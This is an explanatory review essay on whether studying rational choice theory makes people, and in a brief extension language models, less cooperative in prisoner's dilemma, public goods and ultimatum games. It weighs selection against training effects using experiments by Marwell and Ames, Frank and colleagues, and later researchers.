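# Does training in rational choice theory make agents less cooperative?

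## The question, the games and the rival explanations

Marwell and Ames (1981), in *Economists Free Ride, Does Anyone Else?*, reported that first-semester graduate students in economics put 20 percent of their tokens into a fund that paid the whole group, while high school students in a nearly identical experiment put in 42 percent. They offered two explanations without choosing between them. Economics may attract people who already think about money this way, or economists may come to behave as their theories describe.

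Researchers have disagreed for more than forty years about whether training in rational choice theory makes people less cooperative. A similar dispute now concerns language models, which are AI systems that produce text and increasingly act on people's behalf. It arose because some of these models cooperate less when they reason step by step about payoffs or after further training on economic problems.

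The question in the title is too vague for an experiment to answer. "Less cooperative" needs a comparison. Most studies compare economics students with students of other subjects, some follow the same students through a course, and a few assign the teaching at random. "Training" can mean a doctorate, one semester with a particular lecturer or a short talk. The answer may also depend on the situation. In *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?*, Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993) found that economics majors defected (took the option that paid them more at their partner's expense) much more often than other students in some versions of a game, but hardly more often when the players could first promise each other to cooperate. A usable version of the question is whether a particular kind of training lowers the rate at which people cooperate in a particular situation, compared with what the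 same people would have done without it.

### The games

Most of the evidence comes from a handful of games that experimenters have people play for money. The *prisoner's dilemma* has two players, each of whom chooses to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. These are the payoffs that Frank and colleagues used, in dollars, with your own payoff first:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
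|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **You defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If your partner cooperates, you get $2 by cooperating and $3 by defecting. If your partner defects, you get $0 by cooperating and $1 by defecting. Defection pays $1 more either way, which makes it a *dominant strategy*, a choice that pays a player more whatever the others do. Your partner faces the same payoffs, so if you both choose the dominant strategy, you each get $1 when you could have had $2. Mutual defection is also the game's only *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own. If one player switches to cooperation while the other still defects, the one who switches drops from $1 to $0, whereas from mutual cooperation either player could go from $2 to $3 by defecting.

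The order of the payoffs matters more than their exact values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the general condition as T > R > P > S, where T is the temptation to defect alone, R is the reward for joint cooperation, P is the punishment for joint defection, and S is the "sucker" payoff for cooperating alone. Economists and psychologists use the wider term *social dilemma* for any situation in which each agent gains by not cooperating, but all are worse off if nobody cooperates than if everybody does.

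The argument for defection applies to a *one-shot* game, which two players play only once. In a *repeated* game, the same players meet again and can reward or punish earlier choices, so a player who defects now may lose more later than they gain. This distinction dates back to the game's origins. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation had two colleagues play the game one hundred times in a row in 1950, and the pair did not settle into constant defection. The mathematician John Nash replied that this left open whether defection would be rational in a single play.

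The *public goods game* extends the dilemma to a group. Each of N players receives an endowment e and contributes some part of it, c, to a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among all the players, whether or not they paid in:

payoff = e − c + (multiplier × total contributions) / N

Suppose four players have 10 dollars each and the multiplier is 2. Each dollar contributed becomes two, split equally among all four players, so the giver gets back 50 cents, for a net loss of 50 cents, and the other three gain 50 cents each. If all four contribute everything, each ends with 10 − 10 + (2 × 40)/4 = 20 dollars. If nobody contributes, each keeps 10. If three contribute everything and the fourth gives nothing, the three contributors end with 15 each and the fourth with 25. The fourth player is *free-riding*, the usual term for defection in this game.

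The same conflict arises whenever the multiplier is greater than 1 and smaller than the number of players, but its strength varies considerably. In their basic experiment, Marwell and Ames told subjects that they belonged to groups of eighty. Subjects could cash each token for one cent or put it in the group fund, which paid out about 2.2 cents per token, shared among the group. A giver therefore got back less than three hundredths of a cent for each token.

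People do not, on the whole, follow the dominant strategy in either game. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) cites pooled human results of about 37 percent cooperation in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas and average contributions of 37.7 percent of the endowment in public goods games. Economics students therefore look uncooperative against a baseline that is well short of full cooperation.

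Two other games appear often. In the *ultimatum game*, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, both get nothing. In the *dictator game*, the first player divides the money and the other has no say. Neither game is a social dilemma, so their results bear on cooperation only indirectly. Giving away a dollar in the dictator game doesn't increase the total, so the game measures generosity. An offer in the ultimatum game reflects both generosity and fear of refusal.

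A fifth game, the *harmony game*, serves mainly as a check. Cooperation is the dominant strategy, so selfish and generous players should both cooperate. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) found that language models without built-in reasoning cooperated in this game only about 60 percent of the time. Some defections, at least by models, are therefore neither selfish nor strategic, and we can't tell which ones from the cooperation rate alone.

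### Rational choice and self-interest

In rational choice theory, an agent picks the option that best satisfies its preferences given its beliefs. The theory's requirements for those preferences are formal. They should be complete, meaning that the agent prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them, and transitive, meaning that someone who prefers cherries to blueberries and blueberries to strawberries also prefers cherries to strawberries. "Utility" is only a number that marks an option's place in the ranking. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, a textbook chapter on the foundations of economics, says the theory "specifies no distinctive aims that all people must embrace".

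The *self-interest model* adds the assumption that agents, whom economists call *homo economicus*, care only about their own material payoff. The claim that rational players defect depends on this assumption. Suppose that a player in the dilemma above values each dollar that goes to the partner at a fraction *a* of a dollar of their own. Against a partner who cooperates, cooperation is worth 2 + 2*a* and defection is worth 3. Against a partner who defects, cooperation is worth 3*a* and defection is worth 1 + *a*. In both cases cooperation is worth more if *a* exceeds one half. Cooperation is then the player's dominant strategy, even though the player satisfies every axiom of rational choice.

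Actual generosity can be just as consistent. Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, asked whether unselfish behaviour could come from a well-behaved preference ordering. They had subjects play a modified dictator game and checked the choices against the axioms of revealed preference, which roughly forbid choosing x over y on one occasion and y over x on another. Over 98 percent of the subjects satisfied the axioms.

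Researchers can go further with a language model and train it to have particular preferences. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025) trained one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o to choose as *homo economicus* and another to choose as *homo moralis*, an agent that balances its own payoff against the Kantian question of what would happen if everybody acted the same way. The training examples for both versions came from maximising a utility function, and only the function differed between them.

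Economics courses rarely teach rational choice theory separately from the assumption that people are selfish. Yezer, Goldfarb and Poppen (1996), in *Does Studying Economics Discourage Cooperation?*, acknowledge that introductory microeconomics assumes rationally selfish behaviour, but they add that it also teaches the mutual gains from trade to students who mostly arrive believing that every market transaction has a winner and a loser. Studies of economics students therefore measure the combined effect of these lessons. If the lessons together lower cooperation, that alone does not show that rational choice theory is responsible, and some of them may increase cooperation.

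### Selection and training

A *selection effect* is a difference between trained and untrained people that was already there before the training, because different kinds of people chose it. A *training effect*, which much of the literature calls indoctrination, is a change in behaviour that the training causes. Both can occur at once. The table gives invented cooperation rates for four imaginary universities. A researcher who tested only final-year students would find the same 20-point gap at each.

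| What happened | Economics majors at entry | Others at entry | Economics majors in final year | Others in final year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection only | 40% | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| Training only | 60% | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| Selection and training | 50% | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| Training holds back a rise | 40% | 40% | 40% | 60% |

In the bottom row, students of other subjects grow more cooperative over time while the economics majors stay the same, perhaps because economics cancels an effect of growing older. Frank and colleagues relied on roughly this pattern as evidence for training. The evidence is ambiguous, though, because the other students' courses might have raised their cooperation while economics did nothing, and Frank and colleagues say they cannot tell what those courses contributed.

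Testing students on arrival helps, but some have already studied economics at school. Selection can also continue after the first day. Frey and Meier, in *Are Political Economists Selfish and Indoctrinated?*, point out that students who pass their exams may be less willing to give than those who drop out. Average willingness to give among the remaining students would then fall even if no individual had changed.

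Frank and colleagues argue that training contributes to the gap in cooperation between economics students and others, though they concede that their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence that the gap exists. Frey and Meier, who studied donations by students at the University of Zurich, attribute the gap to selection. Yezer and colleagues deny that economics students are less cooperative in real life, because students in economics classes returned more lost envelopes of cash than students in other classes. Etzioni (2015) reviewed the literature in *The Moral Effects of Economic Teaching* and concluded that selection and training both play a role. Part of the disagreement is over which behaviour counts. Yezer and colleagues accept that the evidence fits the idea that economics changes how students play games and answer surveys, but they object to drawing conclusions from this about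 how students behave in real life.

Etzioni's review is the broadest and has the loosest method. He sorts studies by whether they favour selection or training. For selection, he cites work in which beginners in economics already differed from other students and further study did not widen the difference, including experiments on bribe-taking and surveys of personal values. For training, he relies on the surveys in which Frank and colleagues asked students about honesty before and after a course. He also cites a 2011 study by Yoram Bauman and Elaina Rose, which found signs of both: economics majors gave little to social programmes however many classes they had taken, and non-majors who had taken economics were less likely to give than those who had not. He lists exceptions too, including studies that found no gap and two in which economists behaved better than others.

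The review has weaknesses that affect its verdict. Etzioni pools no effect sizes, and he counts opinions, such as whether a vendor acts unfairly by charging more for water on a hot day, alongside actual defection. He treats the honesty surveys as the more convincing evidence for training, but does not mention that Yezer and colleagues repeated them and found no change significant at the 5 percent level. "Both" is a fair reading of a mixed literature, but it does not give the size of either effect.

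### The question for language models

Researchers have tried three quite different treatments on language models, and only one of them resembles taking a course.

*Chain-of-thought prompting* means instructing a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) varied the number of these steps when GPT-4o played a public goods game. The game had four players and doubled contributions, as in the case worked above, except that the model had to give everything or nothing. The same model plays in every condition, so no selection effect can arise. But the model has not learned anything either, so the closest human counterpart is a person whom an experimenter tells to think before choosing.

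A *reasoning model* is one trained to produce a long chain of reasoning before its answer. Li and Shirado also compared such models with others from the same companies, such as OpenAI's o1 with GPT-4o. This has the same weakness as comparing majors with non-majors, because two models usually differ in much besides reasoning. These other differences matter in practice. Across 25 models from seven developers, Affonso found that the developer explained more of the variation in cooperation than reasoning capability did.

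*Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on chosen examples or rewards, which changes its parameters. It is the closest equivalent to an economics degree, and researchers can test the same model before and after, using it as its own control. The meaning of any change in cooperation then depends mainly on what the model was trained to do. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Like an Economist*, trained a small open model on economics problems with known correct answers, then tested it on games that were not part of the training. A fall in cooperation there would be a side effect of learning economics, which is what critics of economics teaching allege about students. Lu and colleagues instead trained their *homo economicus* model on the choices of a self-interested player in games such as the prisoner's dilemma, so if it defects more, it has learned the behaviour it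 was trained to produce.

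## What theory predicts: how the training could change choices

An economics course could lower cooperation in at least five ways, only one of which requires students to become more selfish. Students might understand the payoffs better, care less about the other player, expect the other player to defect, come to see defection as permitted, or treat the experiment as a test with a textbook answer. Any of these could lead a student to defect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, but they lead to different predictions in other situations.

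### Five routes from the classroom to a choice

Some untrained players may cooperate only because they have not noticed that defection is the dominant strategy. A course that improves their *understanding* would lower cooperation in the one-shot game without changing what they want. It should also raise cooperation in games where cooperating earns a player more, such as the harmony game, and a good explanation of the rules should close the gap between trained and untrained players. Frank and colleagues briefed all their subjects at length and used a questionnaire to check that they understood the payoffs. The economics majors still defected more, so confusion about payoffs probably explains little of the gap in that experiment.

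Critics of economics teaching usually argue that it reduces students' *concern for others*. A student who cares less about other people's payoffs should give less in the dictator game and be more willing to defect against a partner who is certain to cooperate. Teaching could also push preferences the other way, as Lu and colleagues tried to do for a language model with their Kantian utility function.

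The self-interest model also predicts how other people behave, so learning it can change students' *expectations*. Frank and colleagues asked two groups of Cornell students what they would do if they knew that their partner would defect. In an economics class, 30 of 31 said they would defect too, as did 36 of 41 students from other subjects. So a student may still want to cooperate with people who cooperate, but defect because she doubts that her partner will. This doubt could also come from classmates. Quartz's *Economics is making us greedier* points out that if economics attracts selfish people, its students spend their time among others who believe in self-interest and act on it. Their low expectations might then be accurate, at least about their classmates.

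A course may also give students permission to defect. *Does Economics Make you Selfish?* (Girardi, Mamunuru and colleagues, 2019) lists "moral wiggle room" as one way economics could cause selfish behaviour. The term means roughly an excuse that lets people act selfishly without thinking badly of themselves. *The games economists play* (Gerlach, 2017) describes a related idea from theories of social norms. People first decide what kind of situation they are in, then follow the rule they associate with it if they consider it the proper standard and expect others to follow it. Someone who has learned to see a situation as a strategic game may not think a rule about sharing applies. If so, describing the same payoffs differently could restore cooperation.

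Finally, students may give the *textbook answer*. Frey and Meier warn that economists may see an experiment as "an IQ test of sorts" (a phrase from a 1988 book by Robert Frank) and play the equilibrium they learned in class without applying it to real life. If so, the gap should be widest in games from the syllabus and disappear in decisions that students do not recognise as games. Frank and colleagues recruited many of their subjects from courses that covered the prisoner's dilemma, which made confusion less likely but a textbook answer more likely. Surveys have a similar problem. Conversable Economist's *Maybe Studying Economics Does Not Make You Selfish* (2024) notes that a course might make people more willing to admit selfish motives without changing what they do.

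### How beliefs can change a choice while values stay the same

A model by two economists shows how expectations can reverse a choice on their own. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, suppose that some people dislike unequal outcomes, whichever side they are on. With two players, the utility function is:

utility = own payoff − *a* × (partner's lead over you) − *b* × (your lead over partner)

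A lead counts as zero if the difference runs the other way. The weight *a* measures something like envy and *b* something like guilt. (The earlier example used *a* for a different quantity, the value a player puts on the partner's dollars.) Someone with *b* = 0.5 who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and handing it to the partner. With the payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 dollars from the previous section, your utilities are:

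| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 2 | 0 − 3*a* |
| **You defect** | 3 − 3*b* | 1 |

Against a partner who is sure to cooperate, cooperation is best if 2 is at least 3 − 3*b*, which means that *b* must be at least 1/3. Against a partner who is sure to defect, defection is always better. A player with enough guilt therefore has to estimate the probability *p* that the partner will cooperate. Weighting each column by its probability, cooperation is best if

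*p* ≥ (1 + 3*a*) / (3*a* + 3*b*)

For example, a student with *a* = 0 and *b* = 0.6 has a threshold of 1/1.8, or about 0.56. Before a course she believes that *p* is 0.7, so cooperation is worth 1.40 to her and defection 1.14. If the course lowers her estimate to 0.5, cooperation is worth 1.00 and defection 1.10, so she defects, although she dislikes inequality as much as before.

This loss of confidence matters for *conditional cooperators*, people who want to cooperate only if others do. It would not change the choice of a purely selfish student, who would have defected anyway. It also would not change the choice of a student who values each of her partner's dollars at a fixed fraction of her own, like the altruist in the previous section, because with these payoffs her gain or loss from cooperating is the same whatever the partner does.

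The example makes cooperation look easier than it is in Fehr and Schmidt's own model, which requires *b* to be no larger than *a*. If both are 0.6, the threshold rises to 0.78, and the student would already have defected at 0.7. Fehr and Schmidt chose a rough distribution of weights to fit behaviour in the ultimatum game, in which *b* is zero for 30 percent of people, 0.25 for another 30 percent and 0.6 for the remaining 40 percent. Only the last group would cooperate, even if everyone were certain that their partner would. Fehr and Schmidt assume that people in this group have an *a* of either 1 or 4, which puts their thresholds at about 0.83 and 0.94, so very mild pessimism would stop them from cooperating.

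These numbers are not very reliable. They imply less cooperation in one-shot dilemmas than the roughly 37 percent observed, unless people are extremely optimistic about whether their partners will cooperate. The simple model also predicts that people in the dictator game give either half or nothing, but about 60 percent of subjects in one experiment that Fehr and Schmidt cite gave something in between. The example doesn't depend on the exact numbers, though, because it requires only that some people would cooperate with a likely cooperator but not with a likely defector.

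In groups, one person's training can also affect other people's choices. In Fehr and Schmidt's model of the public goods game with four players and doubled contributions, the only equilibrium is that nobody contributes if everyone believes that at least one player feels too little guilt to contribute. Even players who care a great deal about equality then contribute nothing.

### When self-interest favours cooperation

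A student who learned more game theory than the one-shot dilemma would also find cases in which a selfish player should cooperate. Suppose that the game continues after each round with probability δ, and that your partner cooperates until you defect once and then defects forever. Defecting now gains you $1, because you get $3 where you would have had $2. It then costs you $1 in every later round, because you get $1 where you would have had $2. The expected number of later rounds is δ/(1 − δ), so cooperation pays if this is at least 1. Equivalently,

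δ ≥ (3 − 2) / (3 − 1) = 1/2

Beliefs about the partner also matter. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, a survey of experiments by Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), also considers a player who thinks the partner is equally likely to follow this strategy or to defect in every round. For these payoffs, the threshold then rises from 1/2 to 2/3. A course that made students more pessimistic about their partners could therefore cost them money in repeated games if those partners were willing to cooperate.

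Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data on 2,415 subjects from 15 papers. By the seventh repeated game that subjects played, 49 percent cooperated in the opening round if the rules allowed cooperation in equilibrium, and 14 percent did if they didn't. For one set of payoffs, the survey also estimates how cooperation changes with experience. With about a one in ten chance of another round, predicted cooperation falls from 49 percent in a subject's first game to 20 percent in the fifteenth. With about a nine in ten chance, it rises from 62 to 81 percent. A better understanding of the payoffs would have this effect, raising cooperation where it benefits the player and lowering it where it doesn't. But subjects were also learning how other people play, so the changes can't be attributed to understanding the payoffs alone.

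The argument for cooperation fails if both players know which round is the last. In the tenth round of a ten-round game, there are no later rounds to affect, so two selfish players defect. Since nothing they do in the ninth round can change the tenth, they defect in the ninth as well. The same reasoning, called *backward induction*, applies to every earlier round.

This conclusion rests on very strong assumptions. Each player must be certain that the other is rational, certain that the other is certain of this, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that even after a long run of mutual cooperation, each player must still believe that the other will defect in the next round. If a player thinks there is even a small chance that the partner will reward cooperation, it can be rational to cooperate until near the end. In practice, people play long games of fixed length much as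 they play games with no known end, except in the last few rounds. Two students who have both learned backward induction, and know this about each other, come closer to meeting the assumptions than two strangers do. An experiment that pairs economics students with each other might therefore find less cooperation than one that pairs them with outsiders, even if the course taught them only logic.

A selfish player who moves first can have a reason to cooperate, even in a single play, if the other player sees the move before choosing. Fehr and Schmidt point out that a second player who feels enough guilt will match the first player's move. If the first player thinks the chance of meeting such a person is *q* and that everyone else will defect, cooperation earns an expected 2*q* dollars and defection earns 1 dollar. Cooperation earns at least as much as defection if *q* is at least one half.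 Fehr and Schmidt cite two experiments in which first movers cooperated much more often than players who chose at the same time.

### Frank's case against narrow self-interest

Robert Frank, an economist who co-wrote the 1993 study, argues that people who pursue only their own material interest may end up poorer as a result. In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, Frank (1987) uses the example of blushing. A blush can expose a lie, but where a deal depends on trust, it helps to be known as somebody who blushes. A conscience may work in the same way, by committing people to keep bargains that will later look unattractive.

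Frank and colleagues apply this to the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Suppose some people always cooperate and others always defect. If they meet at random, the defectors earn more. When a share *c* of the population cooperates, a cooperator earns 2*c* dollars on average and a defector earns 1 + 2*c* dollars. But if people can recognise cooperators and choose their partners, cooperators will pair up and earn $2 each, while defectors will have to play each other and earn $1 each.

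Even if recognition is imperfect, with these payoffs cooperators earn more on average than defectors if their chance of having a cooperative partner is more than 50 percentage points higher. For example, if cooperators have a cooperative partner 80 percent of the time and defectors have one 20 percent of the time, cooperators average $1.60 and defectors $1.40. A course that turned a recognisable cooperator into a recognisable defector would then make that student worse off by the standard the course taught.

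The argument holds only if people can read each other's cues and choose their partners. Frank and colleagues support the first condition with their own experiments, in which subjects who had met only briefly were good at predicting who would cooperate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a related idea from the philosopher David Gauthier, in which players can see each other's intentions, and raises the question of why anyone should expect a player to carry out an intention when there is a benefit in ignoring it. Frank's answer depends on the cue being an involuntary sign of character, like a blush. If defectors can fake the sign, cooperators' advantage shrinks or disappears.

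A greater limit on the argument is that it requires people to choose their partners freely, and nobody chooses the other people who share a beach or breathe the same air. Frank and colleagues consider the versions of their experiment without promises closest to everyday social dilemmas, because people rarely get to promise each other face to face not to litter. Frank's argument is therefore strongest for business partnerships, friendships and jobs, and weak for large anonymous groups.

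### Telling the routes apart

The table shows what each route predicts if it is the only one operating. "Change" means a change that the course causes in the students who take it.

| What the course changes | Partner certain to cooperate | Dictator game | Repeated game with no known end | Choices outside the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding of payoffs | Little change, as $3 against $2 is easy to see | No change | More cooperation if it pays | Depends on what pays |
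| Concern for others | More defection | Less giving | Little change if cooperation pays | Less cooperation |
| Expectations of others | No change | No change | Less cooperation | Less cooperation where people act conditionally |
| Sense of what is permitted | More defection | Less giving | Little change if cooperation pays | Less cooperation if the permission carries over |
| Knowledge of a textbook answer | More defection | Less giving if the game is familiar | Depends on the answer taught | No change |

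Frank and colleagues tried the test in the first column. They asked the same Cornell students what they would do if they knew their partner would cooperate, and 58 percent of the economics class said they would defect, against 34 percent of the others. Different expectations cannot explain that gap. Less concern for others could explain it, but so could a sense of permission or a habit of giving the textbook answer, which is to defect here too. The question was also hypothetical.

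Concern for others and permission are the hardest explanations to separate, because they predict nearly the same choices. An experimenter would have to keep the payoffs fixed and change the rule that seems to apply, for example by letting players make promises. When Frank and colleagues did this, the gap in defection between economics majors and others shrank from about 25 percentage points to under 3. If the economics majors had cared less about their partners, they should have broken their promises more often than other students, since nobody could enforce them. The result favours permission over a general lack of concern, but it also fits an explanation based on expectations, because a promise makes the partner's cooperation more likely.

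Gerlach compared several ways training could change choices in an experiment with 165 students at a British university, using a game they had probably never seen. One player divided £12 with another, and a third could give up £2 to change the split. Economics students offered £2.83 on average, while arts and science students offered nearly £2 more. All three groups said a fair share was a little over £5, but the economics students expected to receive less. Gerlach estimates that these lower expectations accounted for about 53 percent of the gap in offers.

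That estimate assumes expectations drove the offers. Gerlach asked about expectations first, but concedes that some students may already have decided what to offer and assumed others would do the same. Expectations alone also don't easily explain the judges' choices. Among judges who saw an offer they considered unfair, 16 percent of economics students paid to overturn it, compared with 48 percent of arts students and 60 percent of science students. Gerlach attributes this to weaker faith in the norm, but a judge already knows what the proposer has done, and a student who cared less about strangers would also keep the £2.

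Researchers can reduce this problem by measuring preferences and expectations separately, as Girardi and colleagues did with students on semester-long microeconomics courses. Researchers need to take these measurements before and after the teaching, because students who choose such courses may already have low expectations of others.

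## Laboratory comparisons of economics students with others

Most laboratory studies of economics students test each person only once and compare the results with those of students in other subjects. This design can show whether the groups behave differently, and in what situations, but on its own it can't show whether a difference comes from economics training or from who chooses to study economics.

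### Free-riding among graduate students

Marwell and Ames compared economics students with others at the end of a long series of experiments on whether people would contribute nothing to a public good, as theory predicted. In eleven experiments, most of them with high school students, average contributions were usually between 40 and 60 percent of the tokens. They then repeated the first experiment with 32 economics graduate students at the University of Wisconsin, who contributed an average of 20 percent.

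The size of the gap depends on the comparison. High school students in the first experiment gave 42 percent. Frank and colleagues put the average for all the other subjects at 49 percent, but that figure mixes several versions of the game. The economists' tokens were also worth twice as much, so in money the average economist put about 90 cents into the group fund and the average high school student about 94 cents. Higher stakes probably don't explain the percentage gap, though. High school students who had played before gave 47 percent when their tokens were also worth twice as much. Another group, whose tokens were worth five times the original value, gave between 28 and 35 percent, still more than the economists.

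The economists were also older than the high school students, and probably more of them were men. Half of the high school students were female. Marwell and Ames do not report how many of the economists were women, but Frank and colleagues point out that graduate economics classes almost always have a male majority. In their own experiment, men were 24 percentage points more likely than women to defect. If a difference of that size applied here, and every economist was a man, sex would account for about 12 of the 22 points between the economists and the first group of high school students. Age is a weaker objection, because Frank and colleagues found that older undergraduates cooperated more than younger ones, and the college students in the Wisconsin series gave between 43 and 50 percent. But the series included no graduate students from another subject, who would have been the natural comparison.

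The economists also answered questions about fairness differently. Marwell and Ames asked everyone what a fair contribution would be and whether a concern for fairness had affected their decision. More than three in four of the other subjects said that a fair person would give about half or more, and more than one in four said everything. More than a third of the economists either refused to answer or gave replies too complicated to classify. Those who answered were much more likely than the other subjects to call little or no contribution fair, and the economists were about half as likely as the others to say that fairness had concerned them.

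These answers matter because they were the only information about the other subjects that helped to predict contributions. The people who gave most were those who cared about fairness and thought it required a large contribution. This fits the idea that economists don't think a rule about sharing applies to the situation. But subjects answered the questions after making their decision, so some economists may have been justifying their choice. Frank and colleagues add that older students might give less tidy answers simply because they see more ambiguity in the word "fair".

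Low expectations could also have played a part. Marwell and Ames sent a version of the experiment to a small panel of experts, nearly all of them economists, and asked how much high school students would contribute. The experts guessed about 20 percent on average, but the students gave about half. The economics graduate students may have been just as pessimistic, perhaps with better reason. The instructions for high school students described the rest of the group as students "like themselves". If the graduate students' instructions did the same, they were deciding how much to give to other economists.

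### Offers and refusals in the ultimatum game

A decade later, in *Are Economists Different, and If So, Why?*, Carter and Irons (1991) looked for the gap in a different game, the ultimatum game, and tried to explain it. The players had $10 to divide. The self-interest model predicts that the first player will offer one cent and the second will accept, since a cent is better than nothing.

Neither group came close to the self-interest model's prediction. Kirchgaessner (2005), in *(Why) Are Economists Different?*, reports that economics students proposed to keep $6.15 on average, against $5.44 for other students. When receiving an offer, economics students would accept as little as $1.70 on average, and the others $2.70. The economics students were nearer to the model in both roles, but they still offered their partners $3.85, more than twice the minimum they would have accepted themselves.

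Offers measure cooperation only indirectly. A low acceptance threshold is even harder to call uncooperative, because people with low thresholds refuse less often and so waste less money. Economics students' lower thresholds do suggest that they are less willing to pay to punish an unfair offer, much as Gerlach later found with his judges.

The procedure may have affected the results too. Frank and colleagues say that students who had scored higher on a word game became the proposers. Economics students who had learned that wages reflect productivity might have felt that a high score entitled them to more. James, Saroka and Benjafield (1999), in *Are economists rational or just different?*, say that the students only imagined what they would propose and accept. Both descriptions could be right if all the students wrote down a decision for each role before learning which one they had.

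To separate selection from learning, Carter and Irons looked at students who were just starting economics. Etzioni reports that the first-year economics students were already more selfish, which led Carter and Irons to conclude that "economists are born, not made". A gap at entry is good evidence of selection, at least if the students had not studied economics at school, but it does not show that training has no effect. Courses could still widen the gap, and ruling that out would require a precise estimate of how it changes after entry.

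### The prisoner's dilemma experiment of 1993

The experiment by Frank and colleagues is the most informative of the early studies because it used a real social dilemma and varied the situation. Subjects met in groups of three and had some time to get to know each other. Each then went to a separate room and chose whether to cooperate or defect with each of the other two, for the payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 dollars in the first section's table. The experimenters paid each person a single sum that combined the payoffs from both games with a random amount, so that nobody could work out from the payment what a partner had done.

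The groups played under three sets of rules. They could talk for up to ten minutes in the "limited" version and up to thirty in the "intermediate" version. Only the "unlimited" version allowed them to make promises about the game, but nobody could enforce these because choices were secret. Across all three versions, the groups played 267 games, making 534 choices. The table shows the percentage of choices that were defections.

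| | Economics majors | Others | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All versions | 60.4 | 38.8 | 21.6 |
| Promises allowed | 28.6 | 25.9 | 2.7 |
| No promises | 71.8 | 47.3 | 24.5 |
| No promises, first two years of college | 73.7 | 53.7 | 20.0 |
| No promises, last two years of college | 70.0 | 40.2 | 29.8 |

Economics majors might have defected more only because more of them were men. Frank and colleagues therefore used a regression to estimate the effect of studying economics while holding sex, year of study and the version of the game constant. They excluded the 60 subjects who had cooperated with one partner and defected against the other, leaving 207. Economics majors were still almost 17 percentage points more likely to defect than others.

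That estimate has a standard error of about 8 points, so a conventional 95 percent interval runs from roughly 2 to 32 points. The gap is probably real, but it could be trivial or very large. Other factors in the same regression had bigger effects. Men were 24 points more likely to defect than women, and being able to make promises lowered defection by 33 points compared with the limited version.

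Frank and colleagues recorded some of the conversations in the version with promises, and found that every player promised every partner to cooperate. Most economics majors kept their word, even though breaking it would have earned them a dollar more per game. Etzioni reports that Yung-An Hu and Day-Yang Liu also found, in 2003, that economics students' greater tendency to defect disappeared when players could talk and make promises first.

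The two groups differed less in their stated reasons than in their choices. In a questionnaire after the game, 31 percent of the economics students explained their decisions purely in terms of the game itself, compared with 17 percent of the others. Most economics students also mentioned something else, such as their feelings about their partners or their view of human nature.

The gap is harder to interpret because Frank and colleagues do not say whether economics majors mostly played with each other. If they did, and learned this during the conversation, some may have defected because they expected other economics majors to defect. This can't explain the 24-point gap between economics students and others on the separate question about a partner who was certain to cooperate. But both groups that answered that question were small, and Frank and colleagues report no adjustment for sex. If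 the economics class had many more men, this would explain part of the 24-point gap.

### Which students differ, and from whom

The regression assumes that studying economics has the same effect on men and women, but several later experiments suggest the effect differs. Kirchgaessner describes one by Reinhard Selten and Axel Ockenfels (1998), in which each member of a three-person group had a two-thirds chance of winning 10 German marks. Before learning the result, the players said how much they would give to one or two losers if they won. Male economics students gave less than other men, while women gave nearly the same amount whatever they studied.

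Björn Frank (not the economist Robert Frank) and Günther Schulze (2000) found a similar pattern with bribes. They asked students to recommend a plumber and let them choose an offer that included a payment for themselves. Economics students were significantly more corrupt overall, but Kirchgaessner explains that the difference was significant only among men. Male economics students were the most corrupt group and other men the least, with both groups of women in between. Men as a whole were no more corrupt than women, so a simple adjustment for sex would miss this pattern.

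The choice of comparison group also matters. James and colleagues repeated the 1993 prisoner's dilemma experiment in Canada with three groups. One group studied economics, business or accounting, another studied psychology or child studies, and a few students came from other fields. The psychology group defected less than the economics group, but the economics group did not differ reliably from the students in other fields. Women in economics and psychology had identical scores, so the result came from unusually cooperative men in psychology. The experiment had fewer than forty participants, only six of them from other fields and all six men, and James and colleagues call their results tentative. Still, the results raise a reasonable doubt about earlier studies, since a gap between economists and "others" could arise because some of the others are exceptionally cooperative.

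The same doubt applies to an experiment by Charles Bram Cadsby and Elizabeth Maynes (1998), who compared economics and business students with nurses. Nurses have chosen a caring profession, so they are hardly a neutral baseline. Free-riding was one equilibrium of the game, but the players could also reach an efficient equilibrium by cooperating. Etzioni reports that the economics and business students were still more prone to defect.

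Marwell and Ames had used a payoff schedule that allows more than one equilibrium. Their group fund paid almost nothing until contributions passed 8,000 tokens, and then paid about 3.8 cents for every token, including the first 8,000. A selfish player might contribute if the contribution is likely to decide whether the group reaches the threshold, and keep everything if the others are likely to give too little. So a selfish player who understands the payoffs won't necessarily free-ride. If economics students free-ride more in such a game, it may be because they expect the other players to contribute less, or because they care less about the group's success.

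Some studies found no clear gap. Etzioni lists an experiment on gender and cooperation by Stephanie Seguino, Thomas Stevens and Mark Lutz (1996) among those that did not find the expected selfishness. He also lists two later studies, by Ali Ahmed (2008) and by Marlies Ahlert, Katja Funke and Lars Schwettmann (2013), in which economics students looked more selfish but the difference was not statistically significant. These results don't necessarily contradict the 1993 experiment. Its interval runs from 2 to 32 points, which is consistent with a true gap of 10 points, and small studies would often fail to detect a gap that size.

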